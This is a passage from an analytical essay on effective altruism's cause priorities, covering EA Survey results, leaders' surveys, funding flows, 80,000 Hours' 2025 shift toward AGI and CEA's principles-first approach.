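Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to ordinary donors. Someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year cannot exhaust the best opportunities in any cause, so falling returns give them no reason to spread their money. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that a dislike of risk or of unknown odds can be a reason to do so. If two charities each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success, splitting a gift between them raises the chance of helping somebody from 50 to 75 per cent. The expected amount of good stays the same, so a donor who cares only about expected good gains nothing by splitting the gift.

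## What surveys and spending show about effective altruists' priorities

Few effective altruists want all of the movement's resources to go to one cause. Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, and in 2024 it asked people in the movement how they would divide those resources between broad areas. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, gives the averages as 36.6 per cent for helping people in the near term, 35 per cent for longtermist causes and 24.3 per cent for helping animals in the near term. (Other causes averaged 10 per cent, so the published figures add up to about 106.)

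Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that answers varied a lot but only a few people gave everything to one area. Averages like these cannot show that on their own, because they would also come out even if half the respondents gave everything to AI safety and half gave everything to malaria. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, used a smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24 that asked about narrower causes. They estimated that no more than about 10 per cent of people would give nothing to global health, with the same limit for AI risk and for farmed animals. Those figures would be far higher if the movement consisted of two camps that each rejected the other's cause.

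### The same question since 2015

In the survey's main question about causes, people rate each cause on a five-point scale. A 1 means the cause should get no resources, a 3 that it deserves significant resources, a 4 that it should be a near-top priority and a 5 that it should be the top priority. People can give a 5 to more than one cause. The wording has hardly changed since 2015, and the 2014 survey did not use a rating scale, so 2015 is the earliest useful year for comparison.

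*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) had 2,904 participants, 2,352 of whom called themselves effective altruists. It found that poverty was the top priority for 37 per cent. In 2024, about 1,850 people rated the causes, and 35 per cent gave AI risk a 5, while 30 per cent gave one to global health and poverty. Both averaged just under 4, with biosecurity close behind. Animal welfare joined the leading causes for the first time. It received a 5 from 21 per cent of respondents, but more low ratings than the others.

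AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily as priorities. Climate change and mental health peaked in 2020 and have since fallen to the bottom of the list.

AI's rise has not produced a movement in which people must choose between AI and poverty. In 2024 about 70 per cent of respondents gave AI risk a 4 or a 5, and about 70 per cent did the same for global health. The 30 per cent who rated AI lower and the 30 per cent who rated global health lower make up at most 60 per cent of the sample, even if nobody belongs to both groups. So at least 40 per cent or so rated both causes highly. (The figure is approximate because a few people skipped one cause or the other.)

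Elsey and Moss measured the overlap in another way, using about 3,000 responses from 2022. They sorted causes into longtermist ones, such as AI and biosecurity, and "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty and mental health, and looked at where each person gave their highest rating:

- 38 per cent gave it only to a longtermist cause.
- 21 per cent gave it only to a near-term cause.
- 26 per cent gave it to at least one of each.
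- 16 per cent gave it to neither, preferring for example animal welfare.

The list had five longtermist causes and only three near-term ones, so longtermist causes had more chances to rank first. A forum user also objected to the labels, because someone can fear nuclear war or a pandemic for the sake of people alive today. The user worried that calling such a person a longtermist would entrench a division that the data did not show. Moss agreed that people support these causes for many reasons, but kept the groups because people who rate one longtermist cause highly tend to rate the others highly too.

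How a survey groups causes can change which one ranks first. In 2019 global poverty was the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose one of five broad areas, the long-term future came first with 41 per cent, Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports. Most people who had put AI, biosecurity or nuclear security first chose that area, as did nearly half of those who had put climate change first. Writers can therefore cite the 2019 survey accurately to show that effective altruists favour either poverty or the long term.

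Opinion is more divided on philosophy than on causes. In 2022, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. "Somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" were each more common than the middle answer, and the 2024 answers also had two peaks.

But a person's philosophy only roughly predicts which causes they favour. Elsey and Moss combined respondents' agreement with four views: that the long-term future matters most, that long shots with large benefits are acceptable, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds. This combined measure had a correlation of 0.55 with a preference for longtermist causes over near-term ones, so it accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in that preference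 (the square of the correlation). The rest must come from other sources, including beliefs about the facts and the imprecision of a five-point scale.

When the 2024 results came out, a reader questioned, as Phib had, whether AI risk was a longtermist cause. The survey team replied that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist area as others. The area's label, which mentioned global catastrophic risks, may partly explain this. But it can't explain why people who agreed that the long-term future matters most also tended to rate AI higher. The case for prioritizing AI may be sound without longtermism, but longtermists are still more likely to put AI first.

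### Newcomers, regulars and people who changed their minds

The largest and most consistent difference is between people who say they are highly engaged in effective altruism and those who say they are less engaged.

| Survey result | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only a longtermist cause their highest rating, 2022 | 47% | 26% |
| Gave only a near-term cause their highest rating, 2022 | 13% | 31% |
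| Average share of resources for longtermist causes, 2024 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Average share of resources for people in the near term, 2024 | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Highly engaged people are more likely to fill in the survey, which affects the headline results. They made up about 55 per cent of the 2022 sample. If they were only 25 per cent of all effective altruists, the share who put only longtermist causes first would fall from 38 per cent to about 31 per cent, and the share who put only near-term causes first would rise from 21 per cent to about 26.5 per cent. The two groups would be equal if about 13 per cent of effective altruists were highly engaged. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the true balance is uncertain.

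The measure of engagement may favour longtermists. A forum user, Grayden, pointed out that it gives most weight to working directly in the movement. An economist at a health ministry who gives away a fifth of her salary might count as less engaged than someone with a junior job at an EA organisation. Moss accepted that engagement is not the same as commitment, but he had found the same pattern with other measures. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which began as a promise to fight poverty, were more likely than others to favour longtermist causes.

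The year people joined makes much less difference to their priorities. In the 2022 data, newer members gave slightly higher ratings to nearly every cause except animal welfare. In 2024, engagement was the only characteristic with a substantial effect on how people divided resources.

Regulars may differ from newcomers because involvement changes people's minds or because people who disagree lose interest. Asking the same people twice helps separate these explanations. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Over those two years, 36 came to see AI as a top or near-top priority and seven stopped seeing it as one. Nine people gave poverty a higher priority than before, and 17 gave it a lower one. Two years later, 42 per cent of respondents told Rethink Charity that they had changed their main cause since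 joining. Of those who had switched, 57 per cent had left global poverty, and 54 per cent had moved to the long-term future.

Some effective altruists therefore did change their minds, mostly in the direction of AI. But the group included only 184 people, all of whom were still interested enough to answer a second survey.

### People who have left

An EA survey misses almost everyone who has lost interest in effective altruism, which could make the case for prioritising AI look more persuasive than it is. If a local group had 50 members who put AI first and 50 who put poverty first, and 20 of those who put poverty first stopped coming, the share favouring AI would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind.

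There is some evidence that disagreements over causes put people off effective altruism. In the 2019 survey, such disagreements were the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in it. In the winter of 2023–24, 304 people explained why they were dissatisfied with the community. Twenty-two per cent said the way it ranked causes was a very important reason, and 16 per cent named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. (Some named both.) Complaints about leadership, diversity and scandals were about as common.

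By 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were more satisfied with the community than people who rated it low. People who rated global health a top priority were a little less satisfied than those who rated it in the middle. Yet plans to stay varied very little with either rating, and about 86 per cent of all respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years. This suggests that supporters of global health were not planning to leave in large numbers, although those who felt most strongly might have left already.

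Many people also care more about effective altruism's method than about any one of its causes. Elsey and Moss report that 57 per cent of respondents thought they probably would have joined even if the community had done little on the causes that interested them most at the time, while almost a third thought they probably would not have. Dropping a cause would risk losing the people who joined for it, but most members say the ideas attracted them more than the causes did.

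### What leaders want

People who run EA organisations want considerably more resources to go to AI than the average survey respondent does. Some of them attend the Meta Coordination Forum, an annual invitation-only gathering. It began in 2016 as the Leaders Forum, according to *Leaders Forum*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Before the 2023 gathering, the organisers surveyed 45 invitees and 41 replied, most of them in early August. The invitees included MacAskill and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.

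The 38 respondents who answered a question on causes said, on average, that 47 per cent of the community's work over the next five years should go to reducing existential risk from AI. The other columns below show the shares they wanted to go to helping people and animals in the near term.

| Who answered | AI | Global health or people in the near term | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 community members, winter 2023–24 | 23.2% | 29.7% | 23.8% |
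| 38 leaders, 2023 | 47% | 14% | 12% |
| 25 leaders, 2024 | 26.8% | 15.7% | 14.7% (farmed only) |

The leaders surveyed in 2023 disagreed considerably about what share should go to AI. The standard deviation of their answers was 18 percentage points, but even an answer one standard deviation below their average, 29 per cent, was more than the average community member wanted for AI a few months later.

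Part of the gap may come from who was invited. Grayden argued that leaders showed little interest in global health partly because the organisers had not usually invited people who promote it. Leaders might also think that malaria deserves far more of the world's money than AI safety, and still want the movement to concentrate on AI because it is more neglected. They were asked what the EA community should do, so an answer of 14 per cent is not a measure of how important a leader thinks global health is.

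The organisers warned against treating the results as the opinion of EA's leaders in general. Many respondents filled in the survey quickly, and it predates most of the recent growth in AI safety.

Invitees also rated statements about how effective altruism and AI safety should relate, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
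| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas | 5.4 |
| Top universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of AI safety | 4.6 |

Going by these answers, a student could expect EA meetings to cover AI, but could attend AI safety meetings without having to hear about effective altruism. The invitees reached no consensus on whether to promote AI safety more than other EA ideas.

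Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reports that the leaders' average share for AI fell to 26.8 per cent, from 47. Some of the fall comes from a change in the question, which now covered only money and listed more causes, including building the movement itself. But the fall was also large across broad cause areas. In 2023 the leaders wanted about 74 per cent of the movement's work to go to existential risk and the long-term future combined, while in 2024 they gave longtermist causes 45 per cent of its resources. Their average agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas also fell, by more than a point on the seven-point scale.

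It is hard to know how much of this drop was a change of mind. Only 25 people answered in 2024, and the organisers had chosen them with branding and funding in mind. Rethink Priorities warns that a different guest list could explain the drop. Individual answers ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent for AI and from about 5 to 40 per cent for global health, so replacing a few guests could move the average several points. Leaders gave AI about the same share as in a similar 2019 survey, and gave more to global health and farmed animals. These surveys therefore provide no evidence that leaders' support for AI has risen steadily since 2019.

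### Where the money goes

In November 2026, as critics in the Trump administration and Silicon Valley attacked effective altruism over AI, Robinson said in an interview that it was false to equate the movement with AI safety. He said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes this remark but gives no figures.

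There is good evidence that the effective altruism movement gave more of its resources to global health than to AI in 2019. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated how the movement divided its resources that year, and Elsey and Moss compared his estimate with what community members wanted in 2023–24. Members wanted 29.7 per cent to go to global health, which was less than its share in Todd's estimate, and 23.2 per cent to go to AI, which was more than its share.

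A forum user put the movement's global health spending in 2021 at $400 million, a figure the user called a "really crude estimate". In 2026, AI safety would have to receive $1 billion from EA donors just to match Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell's charities. This makes it very plausible that global health still receives more than AI safety, but whether it receives "much more", as Robinson claims, depends on the total for AI.

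The total for AI also depends on what counts as EA money. Some safety researchers at AI companies are effective altruists, and counting their salaries would raise the total. But those salaries are not donations that might otherwise have bought bed nets.

Robinson was describing totals, while people who feel that AI is taking over may be noticing growth. If annual spending on health rose from $400 million to $500 million while spending on AI rose from $50 million to $150 million, health would still get more than three times as much money. But AI spending would have tripled, and most of the new jobs might be in AI. In 2026, however, Coefficient Giving's larger commitment made global health funding grow quickly too.

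Spending is also a poor measure of attention, because charities that distribute bed nets can use far more money per employee than research groups can. A $10 million grant might buy well over a million nets, which a fairly small staff could oversee. The same sum might pay 50 AI researchers $200,000 each, and they would write papers, post on the forum and look for colleagues at conferences.

The balance looks different again for movement-building, which includes student groups, conferences and careers advice. Commenting on the 2022 survey results, Devon Fritz cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 72 per cent of the money for this work, and that most of its money went to longtermism. He was not surprised that a cause gains supporters when a funder pays to recruit them, and he thought global health had done well to remain so popular.

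Moss agreed that dividing support for longtermist causes by three or four, to account for their extra funding, would put near-term causes ahead on almost every measure. But he doubted that this was the right adjustment, because he expected spending on persuasion to have sharply diminishing returns and suspected that much of the influence came from respected figures in the movement, regardless of how much they spent.

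Open Philanthropy's views may also reach the community through other organisations. In an anonymous survey before the 2023 leaders' gathering, 23 people rated how far their organisation deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

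The balance of funding could change quickly if effective altruists who own shares in AI companies start giving away large sums. The movement has influenced staff at several of these companies, according to AFP. Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, Rethink Priorities expected "many new major donors" to begin exploring effective giving in 2026, but did not say where their wealth would come from. It planned research to help them compare animal welfare, global health and longtermist causes, which would make little sense if all of them had already decided to fund AI safety.

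If new donors gave $1 billion a year and divided it as the average community member wanted in 2023–24, $297 million would go to global health and $232 million to AI. If they divided it as the leaders surveyed in 2023 wanted, $470 million would go to AI and about $140 million to helping people in the near term. People who work at AI companies might have priorities closer to the leaders', since many of those who care about effective altruism took their jobs because of AI. But a donor whose wealth depends on an AI company has a conflict of interest in funding research into the dangers of its products, so she might prefer to fund malaria nets.

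Shares can also lose their value before anyone sells them, and the movement has already lost one promised fortune, Bankman-Fried's.

### Who goes to the conferences

Global health supporters seem to make up a much smaller share of the movement's conference attendees than of its survey respondents. In 2023 the organisers of EA Global, the movement's main conference series, told Nick Laing, who works in global health, that they roughly estimated 10 per cent of attendees at the Boston event would focus on global health and development. They aimed to devote about 15 per cent of the content to it. Laing quoted their reply in the comments on Barnes (2023), *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. In the following year's survey, 30 per cent of respondents called global health a top priority.

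The two figures measure different things. A programmer who donates to malaria charities but works on AI safety might give global health a 5 in the survey and still attend the conference to talk about AI. People who work in global health also have many other places to meet, while AI safety researchers in 2023 had far fewer alternatives to an EA conference. The forum user who estimated the movement's health spending at $400 million in 2021 compared it with nearly $70 billion in international health aid that year, a share of about 0.6 per cent.

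The same user had met global health supporters at EA conferences who were unsure that "this place is really for us anymore", especially outside biosecurity. That is one person's impression, and the organisers were planning to give global health a larger share of the programme than its share of the audience. The leaders surveyed in 2023 leaned against replacing the general conferences with ones on particular causes, with an average agreement of 3.1 on the seven-point scale.

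Robinson pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York in October 2026 as a sign that the movement was recovering from the collapse of FTX. A larger crowd could still include fewer people from global health, and they may care more about how many colleagues attend than about their share of the crowd. Laing estimated that 10 per cent of the Boston conference would be 100 to 150 people, enough to make him want to go. He wrote that with half as many, he would have begun to doubt that the trip was worth it.

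## How the main organisations changed course after 2022

In March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a small working group on how effective altruists recruit people. The group discussed whether the movement should put less effort into promoting effective altruism and more into promoting individual causes. For example, a student who takes an introductory course on how to do the most good may end up working in any cause, while a summer school on AI safety recruits for one cause from the start.

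*Update on cause area focus working group*, the group's published account, lists eight members: Berger, Claire Zabel, James Snowden and the account's author from Open Philanthropy; Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA); Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours; and MacAskill from the Global Priorities Institute. They met only twice, partly because they had trouble finding disagreements that would change what anyone did. Afterwards they filled in an anonymous survey, which asked for quick guesses rather than careful judgements.

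| Proposal or claim | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at least one EA Global conference with one on existential risk or AI risk | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community-building generously | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Much EA outreach understates, in a problematic way, how far worry about existential risk motivates it | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism or existential risk | 5 | 1 | 2 |
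| Open Philanthropy should start a separate programme of grants for EA as a set of principles | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| CEA should run only conferences on particular causes or questions | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| CEA should take "EA" out of the EA Forum's name | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Effective altruists should stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 | 0 | 8 |

On the main question, most members wanted a moderate shift towards individual causes, and one wanted a shift the other way. Several worried about cutting back general outreach that had a good record.

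When asked about honesty, six of the eight respondents thought that a good deal of the movement's outreach played down its real motive, and these were people who ran or funded much of it. This is stronger evidence for part of the bait-and-switch charge than a critic's selection of quotations, but it comes from eight quick answers and does not show that anyone planned to deceive.

The group had no power to decide anything, and its account reported no radical changes at any of the organisations. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team did expect to spend a larger share of its community-building money on particular causes, but it had begun this shift before the group met.

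Some forum readers objected to the choice of members. A community builder from EA NYC, the New York group, wanted to hear from people who guide newcomers in person. Seeing hundreds of people at different stages of involvement had completely changed the community builder's view of what work on single causes could achieve. They also feared that funders would let established groups decline and then pay new ones to rebuild the same contacts and skills.

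Others pointed out that nobody represented animal welfare, and that a group like Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, could have spoken for causes outside longtermism. A reader who mostly favoured near-term causes asked whether, in practice, "constituent causes" meant anything besides AI safety, and disliked having a funder lead a discussion about the movement's future. Half the members worked for that funder, so even a meeting without formal powers could influence which projects got money.

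### A fund that dropped single-cause projects

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism community, took the opposite approach nine months later. *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Linch, calebp and Barnes, 2023) proposed to stop funding community-building in single causes. "Principles-first" means promoting the method of asking how to do the most good without promoting one cause as the answer.

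The fund had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, for projects as different as AI safety retreats, rationality meetups and fundraising for global health. Its managers had no common measure for comparing these projects, so choosing between two applications could mean deciding whether a career in global health was worth more than one in AI safety. Donors also could not easily tell what their money would support.

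Under the plan, the fund would pay for research that compares causes, for groups that discuss a range of them and for tools that help people reason well. It would no longer pay for AI safety groups, animal welfare groups or student societies devoted to global health. Some groups' eligibility would depend on what they did after they got the money. For example, an EA group for professionals in an American technology hub would qualify if it discussed effective altruism broadly. If its meetings became mostly about AI, it should apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund that supports work on catastrophic risks.

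The new rule applied equally to each cause, but it disadvantaged global health most. A forum user called Jason pointed out that AI and animal projects could apply to sister funds, while the global health fund was not accepting applications and mostly made large grants to established organisations. Linch agreed that this was the most important short-term problem with the plan. But he thought many of that fund's donors would feel betrayed if much of their money went to community-building, and he knew of few grantmakers who wanted to assess such projects.

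The plan narrowed an existing fund and left other funders to fill the gaps. It was partly a response to growing interest in single causes. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund's parent organisation, suspected that many of the groups that sustained effective altruism might decide to work directly on a cause instead. The plan named 80,000 Hours as an example of the broad projects the fund should support, but fifteen months later 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to AI.

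### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays broad

CEA kept its existing approach, though it could have become an AI organisation too. Its board was open to other strategies while it searched for a new chief executive. Zachary Robinson, who got the job, settled the question in August 2024. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson (2024) promised to promote effective altruism's principles "above and beyond" any cause, partly because a community with shared principles can change its priorities as the world changes.

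Robinson did not promise equal treatment for every cause. He expected AI safety to continue to get the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, about 43 per cent of the talks and sessions on the three main stages dealt with existential risk, 14 per cent with global health and 10 per cent with animal welfare. The other third covered questions that cut across causes.

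Money was part of the explanation. Most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team focused on global catastrophic risks, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To run one, he would need a different funder, who might pay less for community-building. Donors can therefore shape a cause-neutral organisation without giving it instructions, which is why Robinson wanted to bring in other funders.

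CEA also tried the one concrete idea the working group had agreed on, by dedicating an EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area to global catastrophic risks. This added a specialist event without splitting the organisation.

### What 80,000 Hours decided

80,000 Hours made a much larger change. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on March 20, 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. Bowerman had been a member of the 2023 working group and became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024.

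80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff now thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. They believed people could still influence the laws and norms around AI before these became fixed. They also thought the organisation could bring more people into the work, and that its researchers and writers could not cover AI properly while covering everything else.

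"Plausible" doesn't specify a probability, and the median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected AGI much later than 2030. But an adviser can reasonably plan for an unlikely date if the work has to be done before then and would matter enough. The decision therefore depended on a judgement about the stakes as well as on the forecast.

How much 80,000 Hours changed each activity depended largely on how much time covering other causes would take away from AI. Listing a job at a malaria charity takes little, so it would still include such jobs on its job board, but more selectively. A new article about nuclear weapons takes weeks that a writer could spend on AI, so it would publish almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI. Its old articles would stay online but might be harder to find from the front page. It would do little or no research on careers in other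 causes and put less effort into building the effective altruism community. Its one-to-one advisers already favoured people interested in AI, but its podcast had covered a wider range of topics and had to change more.

The focus on AI covered more than machine learning. Staff would judge each project by how much it helped AI go better, so preventing engineered pandemics still counted where AI made them more likely. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours welcomed the careers advice that other organisations, such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, already offered. It also suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

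80,000 Hours presented the change a little differently to its two audiences. On the forum, it asked whether "EA values" were still important and answered "Yes!" On its website, it said it stood by its "core values", which effective altruism had deeply informed. The substance is nearly the same, but 80,000 Hours hoped to attract more people who cared about AI and had less reason to emphasise effective altruism to them.

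### Was it still a neutral adviser?

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else.

A forum user called Rocky thought the new work was valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name and at least a small version of its broad service, and to launch the AI work under another name. Rocky argued that thirteen years of refining its advice had earned 80,000 Hours a place in search results and a reputation that a new careers service could not quickly match. Rocky also argued that short timelines increased the need for specialists in some other fields. If transformative AI was five years away, people who knew how to reduce nuclear risk needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

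In a reply on the 80,000 Hours announcement, a staff member said the hard question was how to use the organisation's existing staff and website. 80,000 Hours could still create a separate site one day, they said, but the existing site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was, and it wanted to be honest about that. The staff member agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important.

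Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website, gave a similar answer to another reader who asked about a separate brand. She said that building an audience for a new site would take time she did not think they had, but her main reason was that an organisation impartial between causes should work on the one it finds most pressing and tell people so.

Koehler and her critics meant different things by neutrality. Koehler used the word in effective altruism's sense, in which someone who is neutral between causes can still work on just one, if they chose it by comparing the alternatives and would switch if the comparison came out differently. Her critics wanted an adviser who would help a user with whichever cause the user preferred. An adviser who is neutral in Koehler's sense but specialises in one cause is less useful to people who prefer another.

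Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old service helped 50 people a year into AI safety careers and 50 into other useful careers, while the new one helps 80 into AI safety and 10 into other useful careers. That is a gain of 30 AI safety workers and a loss of 40 others. The change is worthwhile if an average AI safety career does over a third more good than an average career elsewhere. Someone who thinks the careers are equally valuable will see a net loss of ten. Rocky's proposal of a separate AI service would be better than either if it could recruit the extra 30 people without losing the 40, but the separate service would need more staff or money, and perhaps years to find an audience.

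Koehler guessed that the change would at least slightly reduce the number of people who found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. She had set aside an update to its page about building the movement. But the site would still send people to the EA Forum and to conferences, and some newcomers might arrive because they were worried about AI.

Another complaint was that 80,000 Hours had announced the decision without warning. It came from a forum user who had moved from clinical medicine to biosecurity with the organisation's help and recommended it to newcomers. The user argued that with a few months' notice, other careers services could have prepared to replace it, and student groups could have checked the links in their courses. One person replied that the announcement only made official what had long been true, and that being open about it made it easier for young people to form their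 own opinions. The critic came to agree in part. Another reader disagreed with the decision but doubted that notice would have achieved much, because 80,000 Hours was independent and had to act on its own judgement.

### What if AI progress stalled?

The reader who had asked Koehler about a separate brand also asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI stopped improving at an impressive but ordinary level. Koehler accepted that it could suffer. She thought such a plateau would be bad for the organisation's influence but good for the world, and that she would still be glad it had been open about its uncertain views. Someone else pointed out that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it turned out to have been right about the biggest problem of the age.

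But those outcomes affect different people. If progress stalls, a student who gave up medicine for AI policy may have lost several years, while 80,000 Hours can revise the advice on its website. Koehler said the organisation would tell readers that choosing a career based on short timelines was a bet.

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. It gave two examples, new information about the path of AI and about its own ability to help. But it set no date or threshold for returning to a broader service, so an outsider cannot say when it ought to change back. It could have said, for example, "if the length of tasks that AI can complete has not doubled by the end of 2027, we will reopen research into other causes". Such a rule might have forced a bad decision if AI became more dangerous in some other way, but it would have given critics a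 fair test of whether the organisation was willing to change its mind.

AI progress has not stalled so far. That supports the judgement that AI deserved more attention, but it does not show that 80,000 Hours helps more people do good than it would have with its old strategy.

### 80,000 Hours since the announcement

The change soon showed in its output. By the time of its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) had published new profiles of problems such as AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human control. Its new video channel, AI in Context, had released a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario that reached 5.1 million views. 80,000 Hours had also begun to favour AGI-related roles on its job board. It relied more on outside evaluators for roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and accepted that the board might miss jobs in these areas at lesser-known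 organisations.

Views show how much attention 80,000 Hours gets, but few viewers will change career. Its headhunting, in which it gives employers lists of candidates, is closer to the result it wants. It had run 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 appointments they had helped bring about, roughly one for every 20 searches. It had also built an AI-assisted version that cut staff time per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. According to its *Half-year update* (2026), the team shifted back within months towards searches that people ran with AI's help, because a few excellent lists for the best organisations seemed worth more than many good ones. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours was hiring someone to expand its database of candidates, because about half of the people who eventually got the jobs had never been in it.

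The organisation reached 50 staff in early 2026. Visits to its website fell in the second half of 2025, but it attributes this mainly to a cut in advertising, so the fall is weak evidence that the focus on AI put readers off.

80,000 Hours also left Effective Ventures, the legal parent it shared with CEA, on April 1, 2025, twelve days after the announcement. It had said in December 2023 that it planned to leave, and CEA was preparing to leave as well, so the departure is not good evidence of a split over AI, despite its timing.

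By May 2026, 80,000 Hours had adopted firmer language, calling the risks from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" in its strategy (80,000 Hours, 2026). It still described itself as cause-neutral and part of the effective altruism "ecosystem", while aiming at a much wider audience. Penguin Random House had scheduled a new edition of the 80,000 Hours career guide for that month, with two added chapters on AI. All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours published in its newsletter between September 24 and November 30 were about AI.

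The most recent, *It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez 2026), goes well beyond the 2025 announcement, which said that not everyone trying to do as much good as possible should work on AI. It addresses people who think superintelligence might be only a year or two away. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the organisation's podcast, used to hedge when people working to save children or animals asked whether they should switch to AI safety. In this piece she asks them to make a plan that week and apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She calls the request "extremely painful" to make, and tells them they can return to their old work if the world comes through safely.

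The urgency comes from a calculation by Claire Zabel, another member of the 2023 working group. If a year remains and changing jobs takes three months, a person has nine useful months left, and waiting one month wastes more than a tenth of them. If ten years remain, the same delay wastes less than 1 per cent, so the calculation gives people with much longer timelines little reason to hurry. The calculation also assumes that the person gets a job, and Rodriguez admitted that people fairly often give up once they see how much work the move takes.

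At Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Zabel now leads work on projects that would help if little time remains. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of her employer's biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but agreement among a funder, an adviser and the employers the adviser recommends is not independent evidence.

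80,000 Hours narrowed its focus without splitting in two, and it decided against setting up a separate AI organisation.

### University and local groups

Changes among student groups are harder to measure because local organisers can turn an effective altruism (EA) group into an AI safety group, start a second group, or keep the old name and talk mostly about AI. Suppose that 15 of the 40 members of a university's EA group start an AI safety society. The EA group shrinks to 25 if they leave it, but stays at 40 if they attend both. If the organisers instead convert the EA group itself, members who came for malaria or animal welfare no longer have a group for those causes.

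CEA's published results for 2025 don't count the groups that made any of these changes, but they do show some movement in the other direction. Robinson and Howie's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that CEA revived several groups at universities in its pilot programme, including Stanford's. A group can lapse because its organisers graduate, so a revival is not evidence that AI safety had displaced the group. In the autumn of 2024, every group in the programme received more applications for its introductory course than a year earlier.

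Funding has still encouraged groups to specialise. Under the Infrastructure Fund's 2023 plan, groups focused mainly on AI safety had to look for money elsewhere, and the leaders surveyed that year leaned towards having separate groups at top universities. But nearly everyone in the working group wanted funders to keep paying organisers of general EA groups, and in 2024 CEA was still funding and advising hundreds of them.

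General groups can also give AI a lot of attention. In the introductory course that CEA described in 2024, the first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare. The next three covered longtermism, risks from AI and the idea that this may be the most important century in history. In the last weeks, students were encouraged to think for themselves and looked at less common causes.

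### CEA and Coefficient Giving today

Eight days after 80,000 Hours announced its change, CEA committed to the opposite course. Robinson and Howie (2025), in *Stewardship*, ruled out closing CEA, breaking it up or making it an AI organisation. They planned to grow the whole movement, improve its reputation and reduce its dependence on one large funder. CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024 while it cut its spending by 24 per cent.

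In 2025 the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent at each level of involvement, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. That is good evidence of demand for something broader than AI safety, but it doesn't measure the whole movement. CEA chose what to count, and some of the growth came from running more events, including nine of its smaller EA Summits instead of three. Its staff grew from 42 to 66, though 13 of the new staff transferred from other parts of Effective Ventures. For 2026 it aimed to grow by at least 10 to 15 per cent, less than in 2025, so that it could prepare to expand faster from 2027.

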